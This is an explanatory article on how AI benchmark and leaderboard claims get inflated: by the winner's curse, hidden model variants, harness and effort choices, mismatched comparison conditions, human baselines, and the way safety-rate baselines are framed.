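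Reporting the best run also favours models whose scores vary more between runs. On the fixed set of 100 invented items, the standard deviation between runs is 2.7 points for model A and 1.0 for model B. If each developer publishes the best of five runs, A's score rises from 79% to about 82% and B's from 72% to about 73%, so A's lead grows by 2 points. Bjarnason and colleagues found a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs on SWE-bench Verified, which would put the best of ten runs about 2.3 points above the average.

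### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Outsiders seldom learn how many variants a developer tried. One exception is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers to a prompt and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many unreleased variants on Chatbot Arena and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a sample of contests collected from the site between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta, all tested shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta had 16 more on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. The researchers found no private variants from academic labs and concluded that only some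 developers knew about the option.

To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200 and recorded the highest score as the number of variants grew. The paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in its summary of findings and about 50 points for 20 in its main text. Some of the gain is real, because the simulated variants differed in true strength. In another simulation, a weaker family of models with several private entries overtook a stronger family with only one.

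They also ran a live test by entering the same small model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names, without telling the Arena's organisers. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, so the 17-point gap is within ordinary chance variation, but a company that could hide the lower score would have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That gap is roughly twice its standard error, so the second version was probably better, although the test can't show by how much.

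Private tests also give a company more data. The researchers' share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when they had three variants on the site instead of one. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but there was little benefit on other tasks. A company that enters many variants can therefore gain from luck, from choosing a better variant and from training its next model on the prompts.

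Many of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They accepted that private testing has good uses, such as letting the public try models in development. They asked the Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time.

The Arena's organisers disputed the paper when it appeared, saying that any company could submit models for testing and that those submitting fewer were not being treated unfairly. They had also promised to update their policies after Llama 4's release, when it emerged that the version on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released. Equal access would make the contest between companies fairer, but it would not correct the scores, because they would all be too high if every company published its best of 27.

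### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Readers need to know N and r to apply the winner's curse formula to a model's one-point lead, but both are usually secret. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, instead asked how many hidden variants a developer could have tested before its published lead stopped being good evidence that it had a better model than a particular rival.

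Their test starts from the assumption most favourable to a false lead, that all k variants are exactly as good as the rival. The best variant's lead then exceeds m with probability

P = E[ 1 − Φ( (m − G) / √(1 − ρ) )^k ]

Here scores are in standard errors, ρ is the correlation between the variants, and G is the part of the lead that all the variants share, including any bad luck in the rival's score. For a given G, the variants' remaining errors are independent, so raising to the power k gives the chance that none of the k variants exceeds m. E averages the result over the possible values of G. The lead survives k variants if P is at most 5%. For example, a lead might survive 17 hidden variants if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.56. This sets a limit on how much selection the lead can survive, but doesn't estimate how many variants the developer tried.

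Yang and Chen applied the test to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models by their average score on six benchmarks. They used item-level results for 395 of the models to examine 394 claims that a model was better than the next one down in the ranking. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to be statistically significant even if the developer had tested only one variant. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, and significance required 1.64. With so many models on the leaderboard, neighbours are often almost tied. The result provides little evidence about models far apart in the ranking, but most differences of a single place are too small to show which model is better.

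The three remaining leads differed in how much hidden selection they could withstand. The third-placed model's lead would lose its statistical support if the developer had tried three variants. The first-placed model's lead of 2.61 standard errors could withstand 13 to 17 variants under the main assumptions about correlation. Meta tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, and for the lead to withstand that many, the correlation between variants would have to be at least 0.69, or 0.85 after a further allowance for uncertainty in the inputs. The second-placed model's lead withstood 27 variants under a stricter correction that assumes nothing about correlation. Yang and Chen used 27 only as a reference point, and there is no evidence that any of the developers of these models tested that many.

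The correlation between versions' results is hard to guess, even for someone who has the versions. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 school mathematics problems. The versions' results had a correlation of 0.90 across all the items together. But the leaderboard gives each benchmark equal weight, and in any such per-task average, most of the noise comes from the smaller benchmark. GSM8K accounted for 91% of the variance in the combined score. The correlation was only 0.40 on GSM8K and 0.46 for the combined scores.

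That difference more than doubles the winner's curse. The best score among ten equally good variants is too high by an average of 0.49 standard errors if r is 0.90, and 1.13 if r is 0.46. The correlation also depends on what counts as a random draw. When Yang and Chen treated MMLU's 57 subjects as the units, instead of individual questions, the correlation of the combined scores rose to 0.92. Across 12 families of public models, the average correlation within a family ranged from 0.66 to 0.86 when they treated questions separately. At a middle value of 0.7, the best of ten variants on a 500-item benchmark with a 75% score would be about 1.6 points too high.

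### Correcting the top of a leaderboard

A leaderboard produces a winner's curse even if no developer hides anything, because it ranks noisy scores and readers look at the top. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect on SWE-bench Verified. Their February 2026 snapshot contained all 500 items and 173 entries, each a model with its harness. Two entries tied for first at 79.2%.

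The formula for equal variants doesn't apply directly, because the entries differ in quality and their errors are related in complicated ways. Xu and colleagues used a bootstrap, which estimates luck by drawing new samples from the data already collected:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 items at random, allowing repeats, and keep every entry's results on each item drawn.
2. Rescore and rerank all 173 entries on this smaller set.
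3. Take the entry that now ranks first and subtract its score on the full 500 items from its score on the draw.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because scores on 268 items are noisier than scores on 500.

In each draw, scores on the full benchmark serve as the true scores, so the third step measures how much luck helped the winner. Because the entries' results stay matched by item, the method allows for any correlation between them. The same calculation works for every lower place.

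The draws contain fewer than 500 items because of near-ties. Suppose two entries are equally good, but one leads by half a point on the full benchmark through luck. A bootstrap with 500 items would count that half-point as a real advantage and tend to underestimate the winner's curse. Smaller draws are noisier, so the gap has less influence on which entry wins. Each draw has 268 items, which is 500 to the power 0.9, rounded down. Theory gives no single best exponent, but results changed little for values between 0.4 and 0.9.

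Subtracting the estimated excess of 0.90 points lowers the two leaders' scores to 78.3%. Other ways of drawing the items, including some that kept bugs from the same software project together, gave estimates of 1.1 to 1.2 points. Thirteen equally good entries with independent errors would have an excess of about 3 points. The estimated excess is smaller partly because the entries have much in common. For example, both leaders use Claude Opus 4.5, in different harnesses.

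The draws also show how uncertain the ranking is. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of draws, and the third-place entry came first in 26.4%. For each entry, Xu and colleagues found the range of ranks that covered the middle 80% of draws. They then went down the leaderboard, keeping entries in the top tier as long as all their ranges shared at least one rank. This put 13 of the 173 entries in the top tier. Using the middle 95% of draws instead raises the number to 24. Entries in the same tier may not be equally good, but 500 items are too few to separate them.

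The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. The comparison is rough, because the correction applies to the leaders in early 2026 and the winner's curse inflated each earlier record by its own amount. Still, an increase that small is weak evidence that the new leader is better than the old one.

Xu and colleagues checked the correction by splitting the items of 14 benchmarks in half at random, ranking the entries on one half and scoring the winners on the other. The winners' average error was 2.38 points without the correction and 0.73 with it. They also ran simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew the true scores, and the correction reduced the average excess from 1.41 to 0.21 points. Individual corrected scores were still typically off by about 1.5 points, because the correction removes the average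 bias but leaves most of the random error.

The estimated excess was largest on small benchmarks. It reached 3.86 points on LiveBench's instruction-following test, which had 50 items and 81 entries, but was only 0.09 points on WildBench, which had 988 items. Halving the excess takes about four times as many items. These estimates cover only luck in the choice of items. A developer who submitted the best of several runs, or hid a dozen weaker variants, would add to the excess in a way the bootstrap cannot detect.

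### The maximum at any effort

OpenAI disclosed that each score in the table it published with GPT-6 Astra was the highest at any effort level. Some of the benefit of taking the highest score could be luck. If six settings were equally good and their errors were independent, picking the highest score would add about 2.5 points on a 500-item benchmark with a 75% score, or 0.8 points if the errors had a correlation of 0.9. A rival tested at only one level would not get this benefit.

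Effort levels often make a real difference too. When they do, the main problem with reporting the best score is that few users work at that level. Someone who pays for medium effort on work like SRE-Bench should expect Astra's medium-effort score of 72.2%, not the 88.0% it scored at maximum effort.

The best score may come from an effort level that customers can't buy. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post after publishing it. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a test of recent software vulnerabilities, went from 5.5% to 11.5%, and the higher score came from such a level. OpenAI said it was considering changing that score back. Astra's rate on an internal hallucination test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%.

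Commentators disagreed about the changes. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, described the practice as rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI said that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch, while the model version, harness and grading are still being settled. Some of the changes helped competitors, and the 11.5% made OpenAI's older model look better next to the new one, so the changes don't all fit Reuel and Hardy's description. But because of the winner's curse, a team that reruns the disappointing results and keeps the good ones will publish scores that are too high, even if every rerun has a sensible technical reason.

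### ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses

The harness made a larger difference than effort on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional games that come without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores at six effort levels in two harnesses, the Standard and the Provider Adapter. The costs below are rounded to the nearest hundred dollars:

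| Effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model sees the game and can write notes to carry forward, but it has to decide what to note. The Provider Adapter carries the model's private reasoning from one step to the next, and when the conversation gets too long, it replaces the older part with a summary (compaction). Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter at no reasoning effort than with the standard harness at maximum effort.

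OpenAI had argued for these two features five weeks before Astra's launch, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which examined why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly in the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had access to its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

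OpenAI argued that the official harness removes features its customers have. OpenAI trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning, and both ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, keep that reasoning and use compaction. Outside developers can switch on the same features. This is a good argument for using the higher score to measure what the product can do. A generic harness also isn't neutral, since it disadvantages a model trained to work in another way.

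ARC Prize accepted that both scores are informative, but for different purposes, and now reports both with labels. Its standard harness compares models under the same conditions. It also tests whether a model can decide for itself what to remember, which the organisation thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to do. The Provider Adapter tests how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it.

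The more serious problem was that OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% in the same row as 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI explained in a footnote that Astra had run in its own harness, but the 7.8% came from the standard one. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol's 7.8%. TNW admitted that it had also published the 99.9% and the 7.8% together without mentioning the harness. It added that Nvidia had built a harness in which Opus 5 cleared every level.

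The 99.9% also reflects a small choice among effort levels, since it comes from the high-effort run and the maximum-effort run scored 98.6%. Except for the run with no reasoning, the scores in this harness lie within 2 points of each other and show no steady trend, so the 99.9% may be partly luck. TNW found that OpenAI's draft for journalists had given 98.6%. The launch post also quotes ARC Prize as saying that Astra used fewer actions than the typical human on 96% of levels. That figure comes from the maximum-effort run, so the post's two best-known claims about the benchmark describe different runs. This matters little here because both runs nearly solved the benchmark, but on a harder one, quoting different runs could pair the accuracy of a higher-effort setting with the speed of a lower-effort one.

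### One score for two products

A developer can also choose which version of a model to report. In June 2026, Anthropic launched two products built on the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5 was for a small group of approved organisations. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone else and had safety filters that passed requests on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

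The launch post compared the new model with its rivals in a table that gave Fable 5 and Mythos 5 one shared score for each benchmark. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that asterisks marked the results on which Fable 5 scored slightly lower because of the filters. The article gave Fable 5's score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, as 80.3%, but that was Mythos 5's score, and Fable 5 had scored 80%. This error is minor, but the gap between the two products was wider on other benchmarks.

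The system card, which Anthropic published on the same day, lists the two products' scores in separate columns. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Anthropic ran each of the 89 items five times. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, a filter intervened and Opus 4.8 completed the task. If Fable 5 matched Mythos 5 on the other attempts, the switch to Opus 4.8 lowered the success rate on the diverted ones by about 18 points.

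The choice of version changes how large the lead over competitors looks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 83.4% in its own harness. Mythos 5 beat that score by 4.6 points. Fable 5, the only one of the two that most customers could buy, beat it by 0.9 points, which is less than one item on the 89-item test.

Anthropic's system card gives the share of diverted attempts, identifies the product used in each test, and leaves out Fable 5's result on one benchmark because the filters block that kind of work altogether. But only four benchmarks in its summary table have a score for both products. For many of the others, including the science questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the table gives only Mythos 5's score. Anthropic said in its launch post that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the filters and that Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in the rest. That may be true of ordinary use,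 but the subjects the filters cover come up far more often in benchmarks.

Outside testers found that diversion rates varied widely between tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its release and found that Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of the items in its Intelligence Index and 9% of those in Humanity's Last Exam, but only 2% of those in a benchmark of office work. It disclosed that it counted Opus 4.8's answers towards Fable 5's scores.

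*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how other testers handled the filters. Vals AI, another testing company, published two sets of results. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions. It scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when Vals AI counted those questions as failures. Its score on Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because few of Vals AI's other questions triggered the filters. ARC Prize declined to run its private tests because Anthropic would have kept the questions for 30 days.

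The same underlying model therefore had three defensible scores on GPQA Diamond. Mythos 5's 94.1% reflects what the model knows. The 93.18% is the best guide for people who use Anthropic's own apps, where Opus 4.8 takes over automatically. For developers who connected their software directly to Fable 5, the 55.56% was closest to what they would get until they turned that feature on.

Three months later, Anthropic's table for the next versions gave scores for both products on one benchmark. According to Vellum, a company that makes software for building AI applications, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Readers could therefore see how much the filters lowered the score without opening the system card.

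### Ceilings and typical scores

Trying many runs and settings is a legitimate way to look for a model's best possible performance. Someone assessing whether a model could help with a cyberattack should try several harnesses and high effort, because determined attackers will. The winner's curse inflates the highest score, but that score may still understate what the model can do, because the evaluator may not have found the best harness. For example, changing two settings raised Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 substantially from 7.8%.

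A typical score, by contrast, estimates what a user will get from a given product at a given effort level and price. To measure it, the evaluator has to fix the configuration before seeing the results and average over the runs. A developer can publish both the best and the typical score, and the gap between them is also useful. Astra's scores suggest that maximum effort is worth paying for in the standard harness but adds almost nothing in the other.

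A ceiling also needs to be tested on new items if the evaluator chose the winning setting by its score. Running the winner again on the same items removes the luck of a particular run, but not the luck of items that happen to suit that setting. An evaluator with 500 items could choose the setting on 250 and report its score on the other 250. The standard error at 75% would rise from 1.9 to 2.7 points, but the winner's curse would no longer inflate the score.

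On a safety test, the best result is the lowest failure rate, so reporting only the best result biases the reported rate downward rather than upward. Suppose a company compares ten versions of a filter on 1,000 attacks, and each version truly lets 2% of attacks through. If the versions' errors are independent, the lowest rate measured among the ten will be about 1.35% on average. A company that publishes this figure understates its failure rate by about a third, and it will probably see more failures when it tests the filter on new attacks.

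## Choosing what to compare the score with

Most readers need another score for comparison to make sense of a published one. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. That is 6.9 points above OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 2.4 points above Claude Opus 5. Both comparisons are accurate, but a company that wants to announce a big advance will prefer the first. A developer can also widen a lead by testing its own model under better conditions, leaving out strong rivals, comparing the model with people who are easy to beat, or comparing its safety with that of a model already known to fail.

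### Unequal conditions

In December 2023, Google announced that its model Gemini Ultra had scored 90.04% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, compared with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Are People Bashing Google Gemini if It’s Better Than GPT-4?* called the comparison flawed because the models took the exam in different ways. GPT-4 had five solved examples in its prompt and gave one answer to each question. Gemini Ultra wrote out its reasoning and answered each question 32 times, and Google used the most common answer if enough of the 32 agreed.

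Google had not hidden the like-for-like scores. Its technical report gave results for both methods, and The Decoder pointed out that Gemini Ultra won with only one of them:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 sampled answers | 90.0% | 87.3% |

The 32-answer method added more than 6 points to Gemini Ultra's score and less than 1 to GPT-4's. Google could fairly claim a lead of 2.7 points with that method, rather than 3.6. But chatbot users usually get one answer to a question, and GPT-4 led by 2.7 points when the models were scored on one answer. *Gemini vs. GPT4*, by patrickvonplaten on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares the models on three more benchmarks for which the two companies had used matching setups. Gemini Ultra led by half a point or less on two, and GPT-4 led by 95.3% to 87.8% on HellaSwag, a test of common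 sense.

Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, responded within about a week. The Decoder reported that its researchers had raised GPT-4's MMLU score to 90.10% with a more elaborate prompting method called Medprompt+. This put GPT-4 ahead of Gemini Ultra by about 8 of the exam's 14,042 questions, too few to show which model was better. But the result did show that prompting alone could add 3.7 points to GPT-4's score, slightly more than the gap between the two models in Google's announcement.

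xAI drew similar criticism in February 2025. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) gave Grok 3 a score of 93.3% on that year's AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students, and labelled it "cons@64", which means a majority vote over 64 answers. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* describes how an OpenAI employee objected that the rival figure for OpenAI's o3-mini-high came from single attempts. xAI's chart had no majority-vote score for that model.

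| Model | Single attempt | Vote over 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82.0% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | not shown |

On single attempts, o3-mini-high beat both Grok models. It would have needed to gain 6.7 points from voting to match Grok 3's score with voting. Voting added 16.0 points to Grok 3's score and 8.8 to Grok 3 mini's, so o3-mini-high would probably have come close to Grok 3 or beaten it, though the gain from voting varies too much between models to be sure. The contest has only 30 questions, and o3-mini-high's single-attempt lead over Grok 3 was worth fewer than three of them, so that lead is weak evidence about mathematical ability in general.

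Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company had followed OpenAI's own practice. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* explains that OpenAI's charts for o1 did use both measures, with solid bars for single attempts and shading for a vote over 64 answers. But Data Phoenix noted that OpenAI had mixed the measures to show that o3-mini-high scored higher with single attempts than the older o1 did with votes. The comparison therefore put the model OpenAI was promoting at a disadvantage.

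Tools can change a score as much as voting can. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reported that o4-mini solved 99.5% of the same contest in single attempts when it could run Python code. It warned readers not to compare this result with the scores of models without tools.

Readers can check a comparison for unequal conditions by looking for one method under which every model has a score. If there isn't one, any model scored under both methods, like the two Grok models here, gives a rough idea of how much the more favorable method raises scores. A lead smaller than that increase is not good evidence that one model is better.

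### Missing and re-run rivals

The table in OpenAI's launch post for Astra has 40 rows, and four of its columns are for rival models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In those four columns, 89 of the 160 cells are blank. The column for Sol, Astra's predecessor, has only two blanks, so readers can compare Astra with Sol much more fully than with its competitors.

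| Rivals with a score in the row | Rows | Astra leads | Tie | A rival leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 7 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| One to three | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| None | 13 | – | – | – |

Astra did much better in the incomplete rows. The subjects may explain part of the difference, since four of the seven complete rows are coding benchmarks. The missing scores also matter. Fable 5.1 has the highest score in the table on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, 65.7 to Astra's 61.2. But it has no score in 9 of the 17 incomplete rows that Astra leads, so those nine rows can't show that Astra is better than Fable 5.1.

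OpenAI's notes attribute six of the 89 blanks to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 refusing most of the questions in three biology and chemistry benchmarks. Other blanks have an obvious reason, such as those in the rows that test a safety feature of OpenAI's own Codex. Most have no stated reason, but many may have innocent explanations. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at about the same time as Astra, so testers had little time to run it.

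OpenAI handled refusals in three ways. On the three science benchmarks, it left the cells blank. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, it let Opus 5 answer whatever Fable 5.1 refused. On two other benchmarks, it substituted Mythos's scores. A fourth option is to count refusals as failures, as Vals AI did in one of its two sets of results for Fable 5. The blanks probably helped Anthropic, because a model that refuses most of a test would have scored very low if refusals counted as failures.

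OpenAI produced at least ten of the 71 rival scores itself, three on HealthBench Professional and seven on its internal tests. For HealthBench Professional, it followed the benchmark's intended procedure, with its own GPT-5.4 as the grader. Adding a grader from another company would make that result more convincing, because GPT-5.4 may give higher scores to answers written in the style of OpenAI's models. On OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI took the Claude score from the benchmark's creators, who had used the official settings, instead of using Anthropic's results on modified tasks with modified grading. On BenchCAD, the Claude scores come from a version of the test that Anthropic modified in three ways, and OpenAI did not say whether Astra's 95.9% comes from the same version.

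Re-testing a rival's model can lower its score even when the tester has no product to promote. In late 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested Gemini Pro, a smaller model than Ultra, on MMLU. The Decoder's *Google Gemini Pro falls behind free ChatGPT, says study* reports that they measured 64.1% with five examples in the prompt, compared with Google's 71.8%, and 60.6% with written reasoning, compared with Google's 79.13%. Google's filters had blocked some answers, and the researchers counted those as wrong. It therefore helps to check the rival's own figure too, because a large gap usually means that some difference in setup needs explaining.

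OpenAI did keep the rows that Astra lost. All three Claude models beat Astra on the Intelligence Index, and Fable 5.1 beat it by 65.0% to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam. Rivals also lead on three of the six coding rows, although the post calls Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". Two of those three rows come from the benchmark FrontierCode, where Astra finished 0.4 and 0.2 points behind Fable 5 despite having an extra instruction to write clean code that fitted a project's conventions. OpenAI noted that it had not tuned the wording to the test and that Codex gives Astra a similar instruction.

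Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* describes xAI's launch table for Grok 4.6, in which competitors had the best score on seven of ten benchmarks. xAI gave each competitor the best result it could find, whether the competitor or someone else had published it. That rule tends to inflate competitors' scores because of the winner's curse.

When a table has many blanks, it helps to count wins separately against each rival, using only the rows where that rival has a score. Independent testers such as Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI can often supply the missing scores.

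### Which people?

Google also compared Gemini Ultra's MMLU score with a human baseline. According to The Decoder, the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the model had outperformed humans, who score 89.8%. That figure was an estimate of how experts would perform, and no group of people had ever achieved it. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, who created the exam, published the estimate in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2021). They used the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile of each real exam for which they had data, and made educated guesses for the rest. The people they did test, non-specialists hired through an online marketplace, scored 34.5%. A model with a score of 60% would have been far above the non-specialists' score but far below the expert estimate.

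The best-known correction of a human baseline concerns the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had passed a simulated version with a score in the top 10% of test-takers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, took the reported score of 298 out of 400 and compared it with different groups of people:

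| Comparison group | Overall percentile | Essay percentile |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | about 90th | – |
| July test-takers | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time test-takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

Many people who sit the exam in February have failed it the previous July, and they score well below the average for all test-takers, so the February group was easier to beat. Martínez also questioned how OpenAI's collaborators had graded the essays, which makes the essay percentiles less certain than they appear in the table. The relevant row depends on the claim. GPT-4's score was above the pass mark regardless of who else took the exam, but anyone comparing the model with working lawyers needs the last row.

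A percentile depends on who took the test, and those people's raw scores depend on how hard they tried, how long they had and what tools they could use. A person paid a flat fee may start guessing in the third hour, but might keep working if right answers earned a bonus. Someone with a search engine will beat someone without one on most tests of knowledge. A model with web access and unlimited time should be compared with people who have both, unless the aim is to find out what happens when a company switches from one ordinary way of working to another.

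The comparison also depends on how the human scores are summarized. Suppose ten people score 30, 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 65, 75, 85 and 95 on a test and a model scores 70. The model beats the mean (60), the median (57.5) and seven of the ten people, but scores 25 points below the best person. Any of these results could be reported as a comparison with "human performance". The mean is a reasonable baseline for judging whether the model could replace a typical worker, and the best score is a reasonable one for deciding whether anyone still needs to consult an expert.

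In *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from AI evaluations. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support many claims of superhuman performance. Their checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines draws on measurement theory, the study of how well tests measure what they are supposed to.

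*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help with chemical or biological weapons, sets requirements that address much the same concerns. A developer that uses a human baseline should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how it recruited them, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. If it summarises their scores with a statistic other than the mean or the one it used for the model, it should justify the choice. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgment or earlier models' scores.

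On tests of dangerous knowledge, comparing a developer's model with experts makes it look safer. A model that scores below specialist virologists may still know far more than the amateur who would ask it for help. It therefore matters whether the comparison group matches the people the claim is about.

### People and machines in forecasting contests

Two results from Metaculus, a forecasting website, show how much the format of a comparison matters when people and machines perform similarly. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both people and AI. In a separate Metaculus comparison that summer, a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots were statistically tied. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals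 led by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935, so if the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance 93.5% of the time.

A tie like this doesn't prove the teams are equal. The lead and the p-value imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly a 6.5-point lead for the professionals to a 6-point lead for the bots. The result is much better evidence that the bots have improved, since the professionals had led by 17.7 and 20.0 points in the first two quarters of 2025, and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

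Luck partly explains the two results. A Cup has about fifty questions, and luck plays a heavy part, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In the spring Cup, people took the first two places and an AI system from the start-up Preseen came third. On 20 August, near the end of the summer Cup, one bot was in first place, two people were close behind, and bots held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen. If ten people and ten bots were all equally skilled, bots would take both top places 24% of the time (10/20 × 9/19).

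The contests also sampled different people. Anyone could enter the Cup, while Metaculus picked the professionals for the team comparison. When Wilson ranked everyone in that comparison individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. So an AI system could win the Cup even though no bot in the team comparison beat the four best professionals. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of earlier Metaculus results, found that bots did better than members of the public but worse than the best forecasters.

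The choice of bots mattered even more. A team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points per question below the professionals, about as large a deficit as the best bots had in mid-2024. The top ten are the right choice for judging how good AI forecasting can be, but someone who picks a bot without knowing its record should expect it to forecast worse than those ten.

In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, and cited the Cup as one example. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* supports the claim of equal performance on a separate benchmark, which compares AI with people chosen for their exceptional records. Wilson's December results are also consistent with equal performance. The evidence that AI beats top humans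 is weaker because it comes mainly from final places in a short contest.

### Safety claims and the older model

Developers often describe safety as an improvement on something, and a percentage reduction can hide how often the new system fails. "90% fewer failures" describes both of these invented upgrades:

| | Old failure rate | New failure rate | Failures avoided in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
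| Upgrade 1 | 10% | 1% | 900 |
| Upgrade 2 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 9 |

After its upgrade, the first system still fails ten times as often as the second system did before its own upgrade. The second claim is also much harder to verify. If a developer tested each version of the first system 10,000 times and saw 1,000 failures before the upgrade and 100 after, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction would run from about 88% to 92%. If the same number of tests on the second system produced 10 failures and then 1, the interval would run from 30% to 99.8%.

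A small absolute change can still be important. A system used a million times a day would go from 1,000 daily failures to 100 after the second upgrade, and each failure might be serious. Readers need both failure rates, the number of trials and a rough estimate of how often people will use the system.

The baseline can change the percentage as well. On OpenAI's internal test of safety in computer use, Astra's improvement depends on the comparison model and on AutoReview, a Codex safeguard that can block an agent's actions:

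| Comparison | Baseline | Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, both without AutoReview | 22.0% | 2.4% | 89% |
| Fable 5.1, both without AutoReview | 9.5% | 2.4% | 75% |
| Sol, both with AutoReview | 4.3% | 1.8% | 58% |

OpenAI tested the models without extra protections so that it could treat all companies' models alike, which is a good way to compare the models themselves. But OpenAI turns its extra protections on by default, so a Codex customer moving from Sol to Astra should expect a result closer to the one in the last row. A developer could report a 92% reduction in the failure rate by comparing Sol without AutoReview to Astra with it, but turning AutoReview on for Sol would already have cut its failure rate by 80%. OpenAI did not make this mismatched comparison. Readers can detect one by checking whether both models had the same safeguards, and whether customers had them too.

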